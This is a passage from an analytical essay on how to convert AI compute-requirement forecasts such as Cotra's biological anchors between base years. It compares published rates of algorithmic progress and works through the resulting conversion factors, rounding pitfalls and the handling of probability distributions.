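| 0.004 | 9% | 6 million times as much |
| 0.0044 or more | 10% or more | no amount is enough |

The two methods differ by a few percent at GPT-3's scale, which a researcher could reasonably ignore, but the same difference could make the unit useless at the TAI target.

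A short context window could plausibly cause such a difference. GPT-3's window held only 2,048 tokens, while Epoch AI's median judge reads about 21,000 tokens before deciding whether an expert wrote them. A model whose window doesn't reach back to what it wrote ten pages earlier will sometimes contradict it, and adding parameters doesn't help. Its floor must therefore be higher than that of a model whose window holds the whole text. Shah's engineers could probably lengthen the window as part of tuning. The strictest reading of "2020 algorithms" rules that out, in which case there might be no amount of compute that is enough.

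Cotra allowed for this possibility. She separated steady, incremental progress from breakthroughs. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she described breakthroughs as taking the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". A conversion factor can't be applied to the 10% of her distribution that lies beyond all six hypotheses, though a breakthrough would move some of it to a finite amount of compute.

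Holden Karnofsky, defending Cotra's report, thought that something not too far from the GPT architecture was a strong contender for reaching TAI. He treated the date when developers could afford such a brute-force run as a soft upper bound on when TAI would arrive. But he was also counting on decades of new ideas and training environments by then. His argument supports a forecast of dates more than it helps define the unit, because "2020 algorithms" should exclude those later ideas.

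Alexander has the better reply, which is that progress since 2020 can still be measured as a multiplier on compute. Yudkowsky answered that the objection never required a shift to something incomparable, and that a fairly small change within deep learning would be enough if it reduced the compute needed faster than Cotra assumed. One of his examples was a better mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. He also counts thinking time and the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models among these changes.

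Put that way, the objection is about the rate of progress and doesn't make the unit meaningless. Yudkowsky was also right about the rate. Alexander reports a gain of 200% a year, while Cotra and Davidson expected 30%. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that the old methods would level off, remains largely untested. Nobody has used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with GPT-3's original recipe and see whether it keeps improving, and smooth progress from newer recipes doesn't show whether it would. For a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, a recent base year is safer than an old one because the hypothetical training run then depends less on methods that developers have since replaced.

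### Does Cotra's figure depend on 2020?

David Schneider-Joseph, commenting on Alexander's review, doubts that the year in Cotra's estimate means much. Her network hypotheses start from the brain and add a penalty because human designs are less efficient than evolved ones. According to Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, Cotra put the penalty at about 2.5 OOM, give or take one, after comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and Nvidia's V100 chip with the brain. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the machine learning of 2020, and Schneider-Joseph thinks they would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

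For most of the devices this is plausible. A dialysis machine uses perhaps 2 to 3 OOM more energy than a kidney for the same work, and that ratio is not evidence of how good transformers are. The chip is the one clear exception, because the comparison would have come out very differently in 2000, when an ordinary processor performed several thousand times fewer operations per watt than a V100. But that improvement came from hardware rather than algorithms, and Cotra's forecast already counts hardware progress separately as cheaper FLOP.

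Cotra's own text only partly supports Schneider-Joseph. She applies a penalty of only 1 OOM, so if the devices pointed to 2.5, some other judgment must have lowered the number. She describes the adjustment as reflecting how sophisticated architectures seemed "as of 2020", which suggests she at least meant it to have a date. But a qualitative impression is hard to date precisely, and she probably wouldn't have chosen a noticeably different number in 2018 or 2022.

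Her other inputs vary in how much they owe to the year:

- **Computation per parameter.** In a simple network each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per pass, which was as true in 1990 as in 2020. The number of passes per second comes from human beings.
- **The effective horizon.** This depends mainly on what a transformative model has to learn, and Cotra's uncertainty about it swamps any effect of the date.
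- **Data for a given number of parameters.** Cotra took this from scaling laws that researchers had fitted to real networks by 2020. It is the input with the best claim to a date.

So Schneider-Joseph seems mostly right about the penalty but wrong about the estimate as a whole. Converting Cotra's figure makes sense for later methods that learn more from each example, because they improve on something she had measured. But she had largely guessed how much intelligence each operation yields, so converting for later methods that get more out of each operation corrects a 2020 measurement she never made.

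Published rates don't separate the two kinds of progress, so nobody can convert one part of her estimate without the other. A careful comparison could give her figure both with and without the conversion. From 2020 to 2023, the two versions differ by a factor of 2.3 (0.4 OOM) at Davidson's rate and by a factor of 27 (1.4 OOM) at Epoch AI's.

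## Choosing a rate of algorithmic progress

Published rates of algorithmic progress include Davidson's 1.3× a year, Epoch AI's 3×, and others as high as 60×. Much of the spread comes from researchers measuring different things in different years, so a conversion should use a rate that matches the years it covers and the kind of estimate it converts.

Researchers also state their rates in different units. Some give a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute behind a fixed result to fall by half. Others use OOM per year or natural-log points per year. All of these convert to a yearly multiplier:

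multiplier = 2^(12 / halving time in months) = 10^(OOM per year) = e^(log points per year)

A halving time of 12 months, for example, is 2× a year, 0.30 OOM a year or 0.69 log points a year.

### Measurements up to 2023

Hernandez and Brown's comparison with AlexNet gives the slowest of the early rates. They found a 44-fold saving over seven years, so the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, which is equivalent to efficiency rising 1.7× a year. Because they measured the compute directly, the result doesn't depend on a statistical model. But it covers only one task, and AlexNet's 2012 score was an easy target by 2019. A technique that only helps large or already accurate networks hardly affects how fast a network reaches that score.

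People sometimes overstate the rate of progress this result showed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the evidence for a rate of 3× a year. At that rate, the saving over seven years would have been about 2,200-fold.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied the same image test in 2022 and got a halving time of 9 months, or 2.5× a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the 95% interval as 4 to 25 months (1.4× to 8× a year). Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published results instead of retraining a few networks, so their estimate doesn't rest on AlexNet's score alone. Over seven years, a 9-month halving time compounds to about 650-fold, far more than the earlier result of 44-fold. But the earlier result's halving time of 16 months is well inside their interval, so the two results are compatible.

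The standard figure for language models comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Using 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given perplexity, a measure of prediction error, halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7× reduction per year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.4×. Most people round it to 3×.

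The range is probably too narrow. Ho reports in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that he recalculated it with updated data and got 1.5× to 64×. He also concedes a weakness in one of his papers, which assumed that all labs had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued, in what Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

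Other estimates close to the 3× figure support it less than they may seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the rate at about 4× a year in 2025, but this was a guess. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), estimated about 3×, but it studied the cost of running models rather than the cost of training them.

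### Measurements since 2023

Prediction error misses much of what newer models can do, because a good part of their ability comes from post-training. Recent studies therefore use benchmarks, which are standard tests of tasks such as mathematics or programming. But benchmarks go out of date quickly. A test that is hard for GPT-5 can't measure GPT-2's ability, because GPT-2 would score zero, and tests that suited GPT-2's generation are too easy for GPT-5.

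Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both tests. To get from capability to compute, the team assumes that

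C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a multiplier of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

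This result is very sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. If the true k were half as large, the answer would be about 35× instead of 6×. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4× and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×, and the team doesn't know why LLaMA 3.1 is so different. Their full range is 1× to 50×.

Other ways of analyzing the same data give different answers. Estimating k from all the models lowers the rate to 2.7×. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so this method attributes some of the algorithmic gain to compute. A regression on compute and release date gives 20×, but the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate there too. Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so there are few cases in which algorithms improved and compute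 stayed the same.

One can also estimate the rate without k, by finding later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. Ho and colleagues tried this and got a median of 10× a year, but individual results ranged from 2× to 400×. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it deserves more weight, since the main method depends on only 12 LLaMA models. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to show how fast the minimum compute fell. The median rate across scores is 16× a year. The 60× in the title is an average of the slopes, using weights he chose himself.

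The rate varies enormously between the lines for individual scores, from 2× a year at a score of 50 to 9× at 20 and 30,000× at 45. The line for 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a huge amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with roughly a tenth as much. As Scher points out, algorithms don't improve tenfold in a week, and the gap arose because xAI used more compute than it needed to reach that score.

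Errors in the compute figures also tend to push the rate up, because a model with a mistakenly low figure sets a new minimum. An early version of the analysis gave 200× a year until Scher corrected several such errors. The median is a better summary than the weighted average because it stayed at 16× when he removed two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, while the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×.

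Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued in the comments that even the lower figures overestimate progress, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models generate longer reasoning before answering. He still agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress. Scher and Shah then forecast how much less compute would be needed a year later to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025. Although they disagreed about the method, their central guesses were fairly close, at a 20-fold reduction for Scher and 13-fold for Shah.

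In February 2026, Ho reviewed these results for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Unlike the 2024 figure, this includes post-training. Ho found the rate hard to believe because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Partly for this reason, he credits better data with much of the gain.

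The most recent estimate is one of the lowest. In October 2026, Tadepalli combined four published results into a rate of 0.92 log points, or 2.5×, a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. He was studying whether AI could accelerate AI research without extra computing hardware, so he mainly needed to know how fast models are becoming cheaper to run. He gave half the weight to the running-cost estimate from *The Price of Progress*, which is 3.2× a year on one science benchmark. He split the other half equally among Erdil and Besiroglu's vision rate, the 2024 language-model rate and a 1.1× rate that excludes every improvement whose benefit depends on the size of the training run.

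Without the running costs, the other three figures average 1.9× a year, and dropping the 1.1× figure as well raises the average to 2.6×. None of the three training results uses language models from after 2023. Tadepalli's estimate is recent but mostly summarizes older evidence, so it doesn't show that training efficiency has improved by only 2.5× a year since 2023.

| Source | What stays fixed | Data from | Yearly multiplier | Range |
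|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's image score | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification performance | 2012 onward | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Text-prediction error | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Science benchmark score, cost of running | 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark capability | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
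| Scher, median | Benchmark index score | 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across scores |
| Scher, weighted average | Benchmark index score | 2023–2025 | 60× | the same |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's guess | Capability, including post-training | recent years | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Tadepalli | Mixed | 2012–2025 | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

### Catching up and pushing the frontier

The fastest rates in the table measure what Scher calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much better methods extend what the leading developers can do with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is easy to measure using only release dates, test scores and compute figures. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating a hypothetical, such as what the methods of 2012 would have achieved with far more compute than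 anyone had that year. Researchers usually estimate this by training models of several sizes with the old methods and extrapolating.

If all labs used equally good methods and newer models gained nothing from older ones, the two rates should be about the same. But followers know that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs.

That last advantage, called distillation, can be very large. In an early example that Ho cites for Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the larger BERT with 3% of the training compute. This is a 33-fold improvement in efficiency if BERT's own training is excluded.

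Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled from their main analysis. Including them changed the rate only slightly, from 6× to 5× a year. The small change is weaker evidence than it seems, because labs often don't disclose distillation and the main analysis probably included some distilled models already. Scher objects to excluding distilled models at all, because a developer trying to match an existing model will use whatever models are available. He therefore counts the saving from distillation as real for catch-up.

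He is right about catch-up, but converting a compute requirement for TAI calls for the frontier rate. The first developer to build TAI can't distill it from an existing TAI. Training data produced by weaker models will help to some extent, but Ho notes that distillation does little to reach capabilities beyond those of the best existing model. The biological anchors report, the Direct Approach and Davidson's model are all about the first developer. The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how much compute a second or tenth developer would need a year later.

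Frontier progress isn't necessarily slower in every respect. If extra compute at the frontier brings sharply diminishing returns, a better method may save an enormous amount of compute there. Scher considers this possible but doesn't know how strong the effect is on practical tasks.

The difficulty of the target may matter for the same reason. According to Scher, *The Price of Progress* reports that running costs fall faster at higher levels of capability, although his own training results show no clear pattern of this kind. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attribute much of the measured gain to methods that help more in larger training runs. TAI is harder than any target in the table, so applying any of these rates to it involves some extrapolation.

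### Running costs, data and reasoning

The fall in the cost of running AI shouldn't be used as an estimate of the fall in the compute needed to train it. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the paper looked only at open models, which anyone can download and serve, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about 3× a year.

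Even this adjusted rate includes savings in running costs that come from using more compute in training. A developer can train a small model for much longer than would make the best use of training compute, so that it performs as well as a larger model but costs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 1 to 2 OOM more training compute in this and similar ways saves about 1 OOM of running compute. Treating the lower running cost as evidence of a lower training requirement would therefore get the direction wrong.

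Reasoning models shift compute from training to running. Scher checked his rate by comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one came out 7.5 months later, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, which implies that training compute requirements fall by a factor of around 40 a year. But the newer model writes out so much reasoning before answering that it costs more to run than the older one, even though it is much smaller.

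Reasoning may explain much of the difference between the rates before and after 2023. In 2025 Ho and a colleague estimated that the early reasoning models increased efficiency tenfold on science and mathematics questions. Spread over the two and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a tenfold gain is 2.5× a year. Dividing the 6× annual rate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper by 2.5 leaves 2.4×, close to the older language-model rate.

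That calculation is rough because the tenfold figure doesn't apply to every benchmark, but it suggests that ordinary progress may have continued at about its old pace, with one large improvement on top. A forecaster who extends 6× a year into the future assumes that more improvements of that size will follow.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that algorithms improve by only about 1.6× a year when data and model size are held fixed. This is the closest published rate to the one needed to adjust Cotra's estimate, since she treated data as a separate bottleneck. It may be somewhat too low for that purpose, because fixing model size excludes gains from better balancing size and data.

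### What the forecasters assumed

Cotra assumed in 2020 that the compute requirement would halve every 2 to 3 years, which is an efficiency gain of 1.3× to 1.4× a year. Her main evidence was the 16-month halving time from Hernandez and Brown. She also relied on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's reading of an older survey of six fields, in which halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

Cotra deliberately chose a slower rate than the one measured for image classification. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, which many researchers were working directly to improve. Researchers can't do the same for TAI because no TAI model exists to measure. Progress has to come from methods developed for other tasks, and some of those methods won't carry over. A transformative model may also need progress in several areas at once, such as vision and language. Cotra wrote that the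 size of this adjustment was open to a great deal of judgment.

Davidson's halving time of 2.5 years, or 1.3× progress a year, is in the middle of Cotra's range. According to Epoch AI, he used a similar argument for choosing a rate below the measured ones. His figure applies only until AI begins to speed up research.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach makes the same kind of adjustment explicitly, multiplying the rate for computer vision by a domain-transfer factor that represents how much of the progress in vision carries over to the models that might become TAI. The main text gives the vision rate as 0.4 OOM (2.5×) a year, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time of 9 months, but the appendix gives it as 0.55 OOM (3.5×) a year, a halving time of about 6.6 months.

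The higher number could be an average over the uncertainty range. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving-time interval of 4 to 25 months corresponds to 0.14 to 0.90 OOM a year, and the midpoint of those rates is 0.52. Because short halving times correspond to very fast rates, the average is higher than the rate at the central halving time. If this is the explanation, both numbers describe the same result, and only one should be used as the median.

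With the appendix rate, the model's median progress is about 2.3× a year (0.36 OOM), which implies a transfer factor of about two-thirds. Applying the same factor to the main text's rate lowers progress to 1.8× a year.

Two-thirds is close to the other forecasters' adjustments. Lengthening the halving time from 16 months to 2 to 3 years keeps 44% to 67% of the measured rate in OOM per year, and Davidson's 2.5 years keeps 53%. The three forecasts therefore use similar assumptions about how well progress transfers to TAI. Epoch AI's rate is faster mainly because it starts from a faster measurement.

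One reason for the adjustment was that researchers might be improving test scores without improving general ability. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks that the companies ignore. Models seemed slightly more capable on the published ones, by 0.12 units on a scale where the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, but the gap could be due to chance. This is mild evidence against a large adjustment. It isn't conclusive, because even the ignored benchmarks are short, well-defined tasks, and Cotra was worried about abilities that no benchmark measures.

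### Rates for 2020 to 2023 and for later years

For a conversion from 2020 to 2023, the best central rate is 2.7× a year, or about 3×. It comes from language-model data covering those years, and it excludes the later gains from reasoning. It suits the Direct Approach particularly well because that method also defines its target by how well a model predicts text. With this direct measurement, there is no need to extrapolate from image classifiers.

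This rate is an average over 11 years, so progress between 2020 and 2023 may have been faster or slower. The transformer dates from 2017, so a conversion that starts in 2020 shouldn't include the gain from inventing it. The better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann's team found in 2022 does count. No published study isolates these three years well enough to estimate a separate rate for them.

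A reasonable low rate is 1.6× a year, which is Gundlach's result for fixed data and model size. Adjusting the language-model rate for transfer gives similar results. Two-thirds of that rate in OOM is 1.9× a year, and Davidson's 53% is 1.7×. For anyone who shares Cotra's doubts about transfer, one of these rates is a better choice than her original 1.3× to 1.4×, which applied the same doubts to a slower measurement. A reasonable high rate is 6× a year, about the top of the original interval for language models.

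Cotra's and Davidson's own rates are still useful for checking whether each forecast was internally consistent, because they show what each author expected the requirement to be in 2023. But converting a requirement from 2020 to 2023 depends on how much algorithms actually improved, not on how much its author expected them to improve.

For years after 2023, 6× a year is a better central rate because it comes from recent models and includes at least some of the gains from post-training, but the plausible range is wide. About 3× makes sense for someone who counts only pre-training, or who treats reasoning as a one-time gain and is converting to a year after that gain. Genewein and colleagues use 3× to 6× for training. Ho's guess of 10× is a sensible high rate, and 20×, from the regression in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, is an extreme one. Scher's 16× to 60× should be used only for questions about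 catching up.

A conversion that crosses 2023 should use the slower rate for the years before it and the faster rate for the years after. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b were trained five years apart with the same compute, so they provide a rough check. Epoch AI derives a rate of 2× to 5× a year from their scores on the MMLU exam. Three years at 2.7× followed by two years at 6× average 3.7× a year, which is within that range.

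## Turning the rate into a conversion factor

If training becomes g times more efficient every year, a result that takes R FLOP with the algorithms of one year takes R/g with those of the next and R/g² with those of the year after. An estimate R(b) for base year b therefore converts to a later year c by

R(c) = R(b) / g^(c − b)

The divisor, g^(c − b), is the conversion factor. In OOM, the division becomes a subtraction:

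log₁₀ R(c) = log₁₀ R(b) − (c − b) × log₁₀ g

At a rate of 3× a year, three years of algorithmic progress reduce a compute requirement by a factor of 27, or 1.43 OOM. A requirement of 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms is therefore 10^31.57, or 3.7 × 10³¹, in 2023-FLOP. If c is earlier than b, the exponent is negative and the requirement rises.

For a halving time of h years, the factor is 2^((c − b)/h), which lowers the requirement by 0.301 × (c − b)/h OOM. A halving time of 8.4 months is 0.7 years, so there are about 4.3 halvings in three years and the factor is 19.5. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses doublings per year instead. An M-fold improvement over T years is r = log₂(M)/T doublings per year, and the factor is 2^(r × (c − b)).

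The 8.4-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which builds the same exponential growth into a scaling law. The paper assumes that better algorithms make a model behave as if its parameters and data were each multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × data, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, effective compute would double every 8. Either rate alone is therefore too slow to use as g.

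Using a single factor for every estimate also assumes that progress is scale-free, meaning that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

### When the rate changes

If the rate differs between years, the conversion factor is the product of the yearly multipliers, or equivalently the sum of the yearly rates in OOM. At 2.7× a year from 2020 to 2023 and 6× a year from 2023 to 2026, the factor is 2.7³ × 6³, or about 4,250 (3.63 OOM). Averaging the rates in OOM gives the same result, but averaging the multipliers overstates the factor, because the average of 2.7 and 6 is 4.35, which compounds to about 6,800 over six years.

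The date of the switch also matters. Ho and colleagues, in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, found that capability growth in leading models sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Moving the switch from the middle of 2023 to that date would lower the six-year conversion by 0.26 OOM. However, their 6× rate is an average over 2023 to 2025, so a later switch would require a faster rate afterward, which would offset part of that reduction. The speed-up itself is also uncertain. It was slightly below their twofold detection threshold, and on simulated data with no speed-up, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

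Epoch AI's Direct Approach model has a rate that slows gradually. If progress without any limit would reach a multiplier v, and the most that algorithms can ever improve is l, the model uses

l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

When v is far below l, this is almost exactly v. When v equals l, it is 63% of l, and after that it barely grows. The median limit in Epoch AI's specification is 5.2 OOM, or about 160,000-fold. A limit that high would change even a factor of 216 by less than 0.1%, so it makes no practical difference when converting between years in the 2020s, but it matters for forecasts that run to the middle of the century.

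### Factors from 2020

The table gives the conversion factor from 2020 to three later years, with OOM in brackets. The slowest rate is Davidson's assumption, the 16-month rate comes from image classification, 3× is the rounded language-model rate, and 6× is the central rate for recent years.

| Efficiency gain | To 2022 | To 2023 | To 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 1.7 (0.24) | 2.3 (0.36) | 5.3 (0.72) |
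| Doubling every 16 months | 2.8 (0.45) | 4.8 (0.68) | 23 (1.35) |
| 3× a year | 9 (0.95) | 27 (1.43) | 729 (2.86) |
| 6× a year | 36 (1.56) | 216 (2.33) | 47,000 (4.67) |

The fastest rate gives a factor 21 times larger than the slowest over two years, 94 times larger over three and nearly 9,000 times larger over six. A wider range of rates quickly becomes unusable. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments might restrain advanced AI, quotes estimates from 3× to 60× a year. Over three years the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 8,000, and over six years by 64 million. (The 60× is a catch-up rate, so it shouldn't be used for these conversions anyway.)

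Rounding errors compound in the same way. Rounding 2.7× up to 3× raises the three-year factor from 20 to 27. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher states one result in three ways, as 1.76 OOM a year, about 60× a year, and a two-month halving time. Over six years these come to 10.6, 10.7 and 10.8 OOM, so the first and last differ by almost a factor of two. It is safest to keep the rate in OOM and round only the final answer.

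Misreading a percentage can cause a larger error. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses instantaneous growth rates, which compound continuously, so growth of 40% means a multiplier of e^0.4, or 1.49× a year, instead of 1.40×. The difference is larger at faster rates. Tadepalli gives the language-model rate as 0.99 per year, also in continuous terms, which is 2.7× a year, or 19.5× over three years. Someone who took it for an ordinary annual gain of 99% would get 2× a year, or 8× over three years. By contrast, the 200% a year in Astral Codex Ten is an ordinary annual gain, so it means 3× a year.

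Year labels are also imprecise. The gap between "2020" and "2023" could be just over two years (December 2020 to January 2023) or almost four (January 2020 to December 2023). At 3× a year, the conversion could therefore be anything from about 1 to 1.9 OOM. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues avoid this by using fractions of a year, based on each model's publication date. Compute requirements rarely have an exact date, so the sensible convention is to count from the middle of one year to the middle of the other.

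### Which year to convert to

If two estimates are converted at the same rates, the choice of common year doesn't change the gap between them. Only progress between their original base years affects it. Suppose one forecaster's requirement is 10³³ 2020-FLOP and another's is 10³¹ 2023-FLOP. At 3× a year, the first becomes 10^31.57 2023-FLOP, which is 0.57 OOM higher than the second. Moving both to 2026 at 6× a year takes 2.33 OOM off each, so the gap is still 0.57 OOM.

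The choice of common year changes the size of the converted figures and how far a reader can trust them. The error in a converted figure, in OOM, is the annual error in the rate multiplied by the number of years converted. Confusing 3× a year with 6× is an error of 0.3 OOM a year, which grows to 0.9 OOM over three years and 1.8 OOM over six.

That favors a base year close to the estimates' original years. With 2023 as the common year, estimates from 2020 to 2023 move by at most three years, whereas with 2026 they all move by at least three. The data behind the 2.7× rate also end in 2023, so converting to that year needs no extrapolation. Using 2020 would keep conversions equally short and leave Cotra's and Davidson's figures unchanged, but a newer base year relies less on methods that developers have since replaced.

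The advantage of using the present year is that a requirement in 2026-FLOP can be compared directly with the physical FLOP of a 2026 training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, a requirement of 10³³ 2020-FLOP becomes 10^30.1 2026-FLOP, which is 4.1 OOM above 10²⁶ FLOP. At 6× a year, the same requirement becomes 10^28.3 2026-FLOP, which is only 2.3 OOM above it.

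2023 is the better base year for comparing forecasts with each other, because it keeps the doubtful rate out of those comparisons. It doesn't make the comparison with the 2026 run more certain, since that run would have to be converted into 2023-FLOP using the same rate. The present year is better for asking how far away current systems are.

### Converting a distribution

Most compute-requirement estimates are probability distributions. Suppose an estimate is lognormal (its exponent follows a normal distribution), with a median of 10³³ 2020-FLOP and a standard deviation of 2 OOM. There is then a 95% chance that the true requirement is between 10^29.1 and 10^36.9 2020-FLOP.

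A fixed factor lowers every value by the same number of OOM. With a halving time of 8.4 months, three years of progress lower the median to 10^31.7 and the 95% interval to 10^27.8–10^35.6. The interval is still 7.8 OOM wide, because restating an estimate in new units adds no information about how much compute TAI needs.

The distribution keeps its shape only if the same factor applies to all of it. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's forecast instead uses two rates, with the requirement halving every two years for the medium- and long-horizon networks and every three years for the short-horizon network. Three years of progress at those rates would lower the medium- and long-horizon requirements by 0.45 OOM and the short-horizon requirement by 0.30 OOM, bringing the hypotheses slightly closer together.

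To allow for an uncertain rate, the forecaster gives it a distribution as well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put the 95% interval for the halving time at 4.5 to 14.3 months. A lognormal distribution with a median of 8.4 months and a standard deviation of 0.295 in natural-log units comes close, with an interval of 4.7 to 15.0 months. Since the rate in OOM is inversely proportional to the halving time, it is lognormal too, with a mean of 0.45 OOM a year and a standard deviation of 0.135. If the rate is independent of the requirement, their variances add:

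σ(converted) = √(σ² + n²s²) = √(2² + 3² × 0.135²) = 2.04 OOM

Here σ is the standard deviation of the original requirement, s is the standard deviation of the yearly rate, and n is the number of years. The converted median is again about 10^31.7. The 95% interval runs from 10^27.7 to 10^35.7, and its width has grown from 7.8 to 8.0 OOM.

That is a very small increase, because the requirement was already so uncertain. A wider distribution for the rate makes little difference. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives an interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months for the halving time, and a lognormal distribution fitted to it would raise the standard deviation to only about 2.1 OOM.

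Uncertainty about the rate hardly widens a forecaster's distribution, but it matters more for where the distribution is centered. On the language-model interval, three years of progress could lower the requirement by 0.7 to 2.3 OOM. If two forecasters' medians are 1 or 2 OOM apart before conversion, whether they disagree at all afterward can depend on which rate in the interval is used.

After 2023, the rate is uncertain enough to affect the width of the converted estimate as well. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives an 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year for recent years. If the rate is lognormal, its standard deviation is 0.55 OOM a year, or 1.6 OOM over three years. If the rate from 2023 to 2026 has this spread around a median of 6×, converting the example to 2026 gives a median of about 10^29.3 and a standard deviation of 2.6 OOM.

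About 10% of that distribution (5% with fixed rates) lies below 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount that developers have already used without getting TAI. That probability remains because the distribution leaves out evidence from after 2020. Conversion lowers the whole distribution, including Cotra's minimum of 10²³ FLOP, while actual training runs have grown. A forecaster who wants to know what the old estimate implies today should therefore convert it first and then update it on the larger runs that have not produced TAI. Someone comparing what two forecasters originally believed should skip the update.

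When factors are drawn from a wide distribution, the median, or the average in OOM, is a much better guide than the mean, which a few extremely fast draws can dominate. With Ho's interval centered on 10× a year, the median three-year factor is 1,000, but the mean is about 1.2 million.

### One draw for every estimate

When a simulation converts several estimates, each run should draw the rate once and use it for all of them. Algorithms improved by a single amount from 2020 to 2023, even if nobody knows it exactly, so a run that assumes a tenfold improvement should apply it to both Cotra's requirement and Davidson's.

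Using a separate draw to convert each estimate creates false disagreement. Suppose two forecasters both give exactly 10³³ 2020-FLOP. If a simulation converts each estimate to 2023 with its own draw from the language-model distribution, the results will differ by more than 1 OOM in roughly one run out of twelve. If it uses the same draw for both, the results will always be identical.

Shared draws also remove uncertainty that is irrelevant to the comparison. Suppose one estimate is for 2020 and another is for 2022, and both are converted to 2026 at a single uncertain rate with a standard deviation of 0.135 OOM a year. Progress after 2022 lowers both equally, so only progress between 2020 and 2022 affects the gap, and the rate contributes 0.27 OOM of uncertainty. With separate draws, six years of error in one estimate and four in the other combine to 0.97 OOM.

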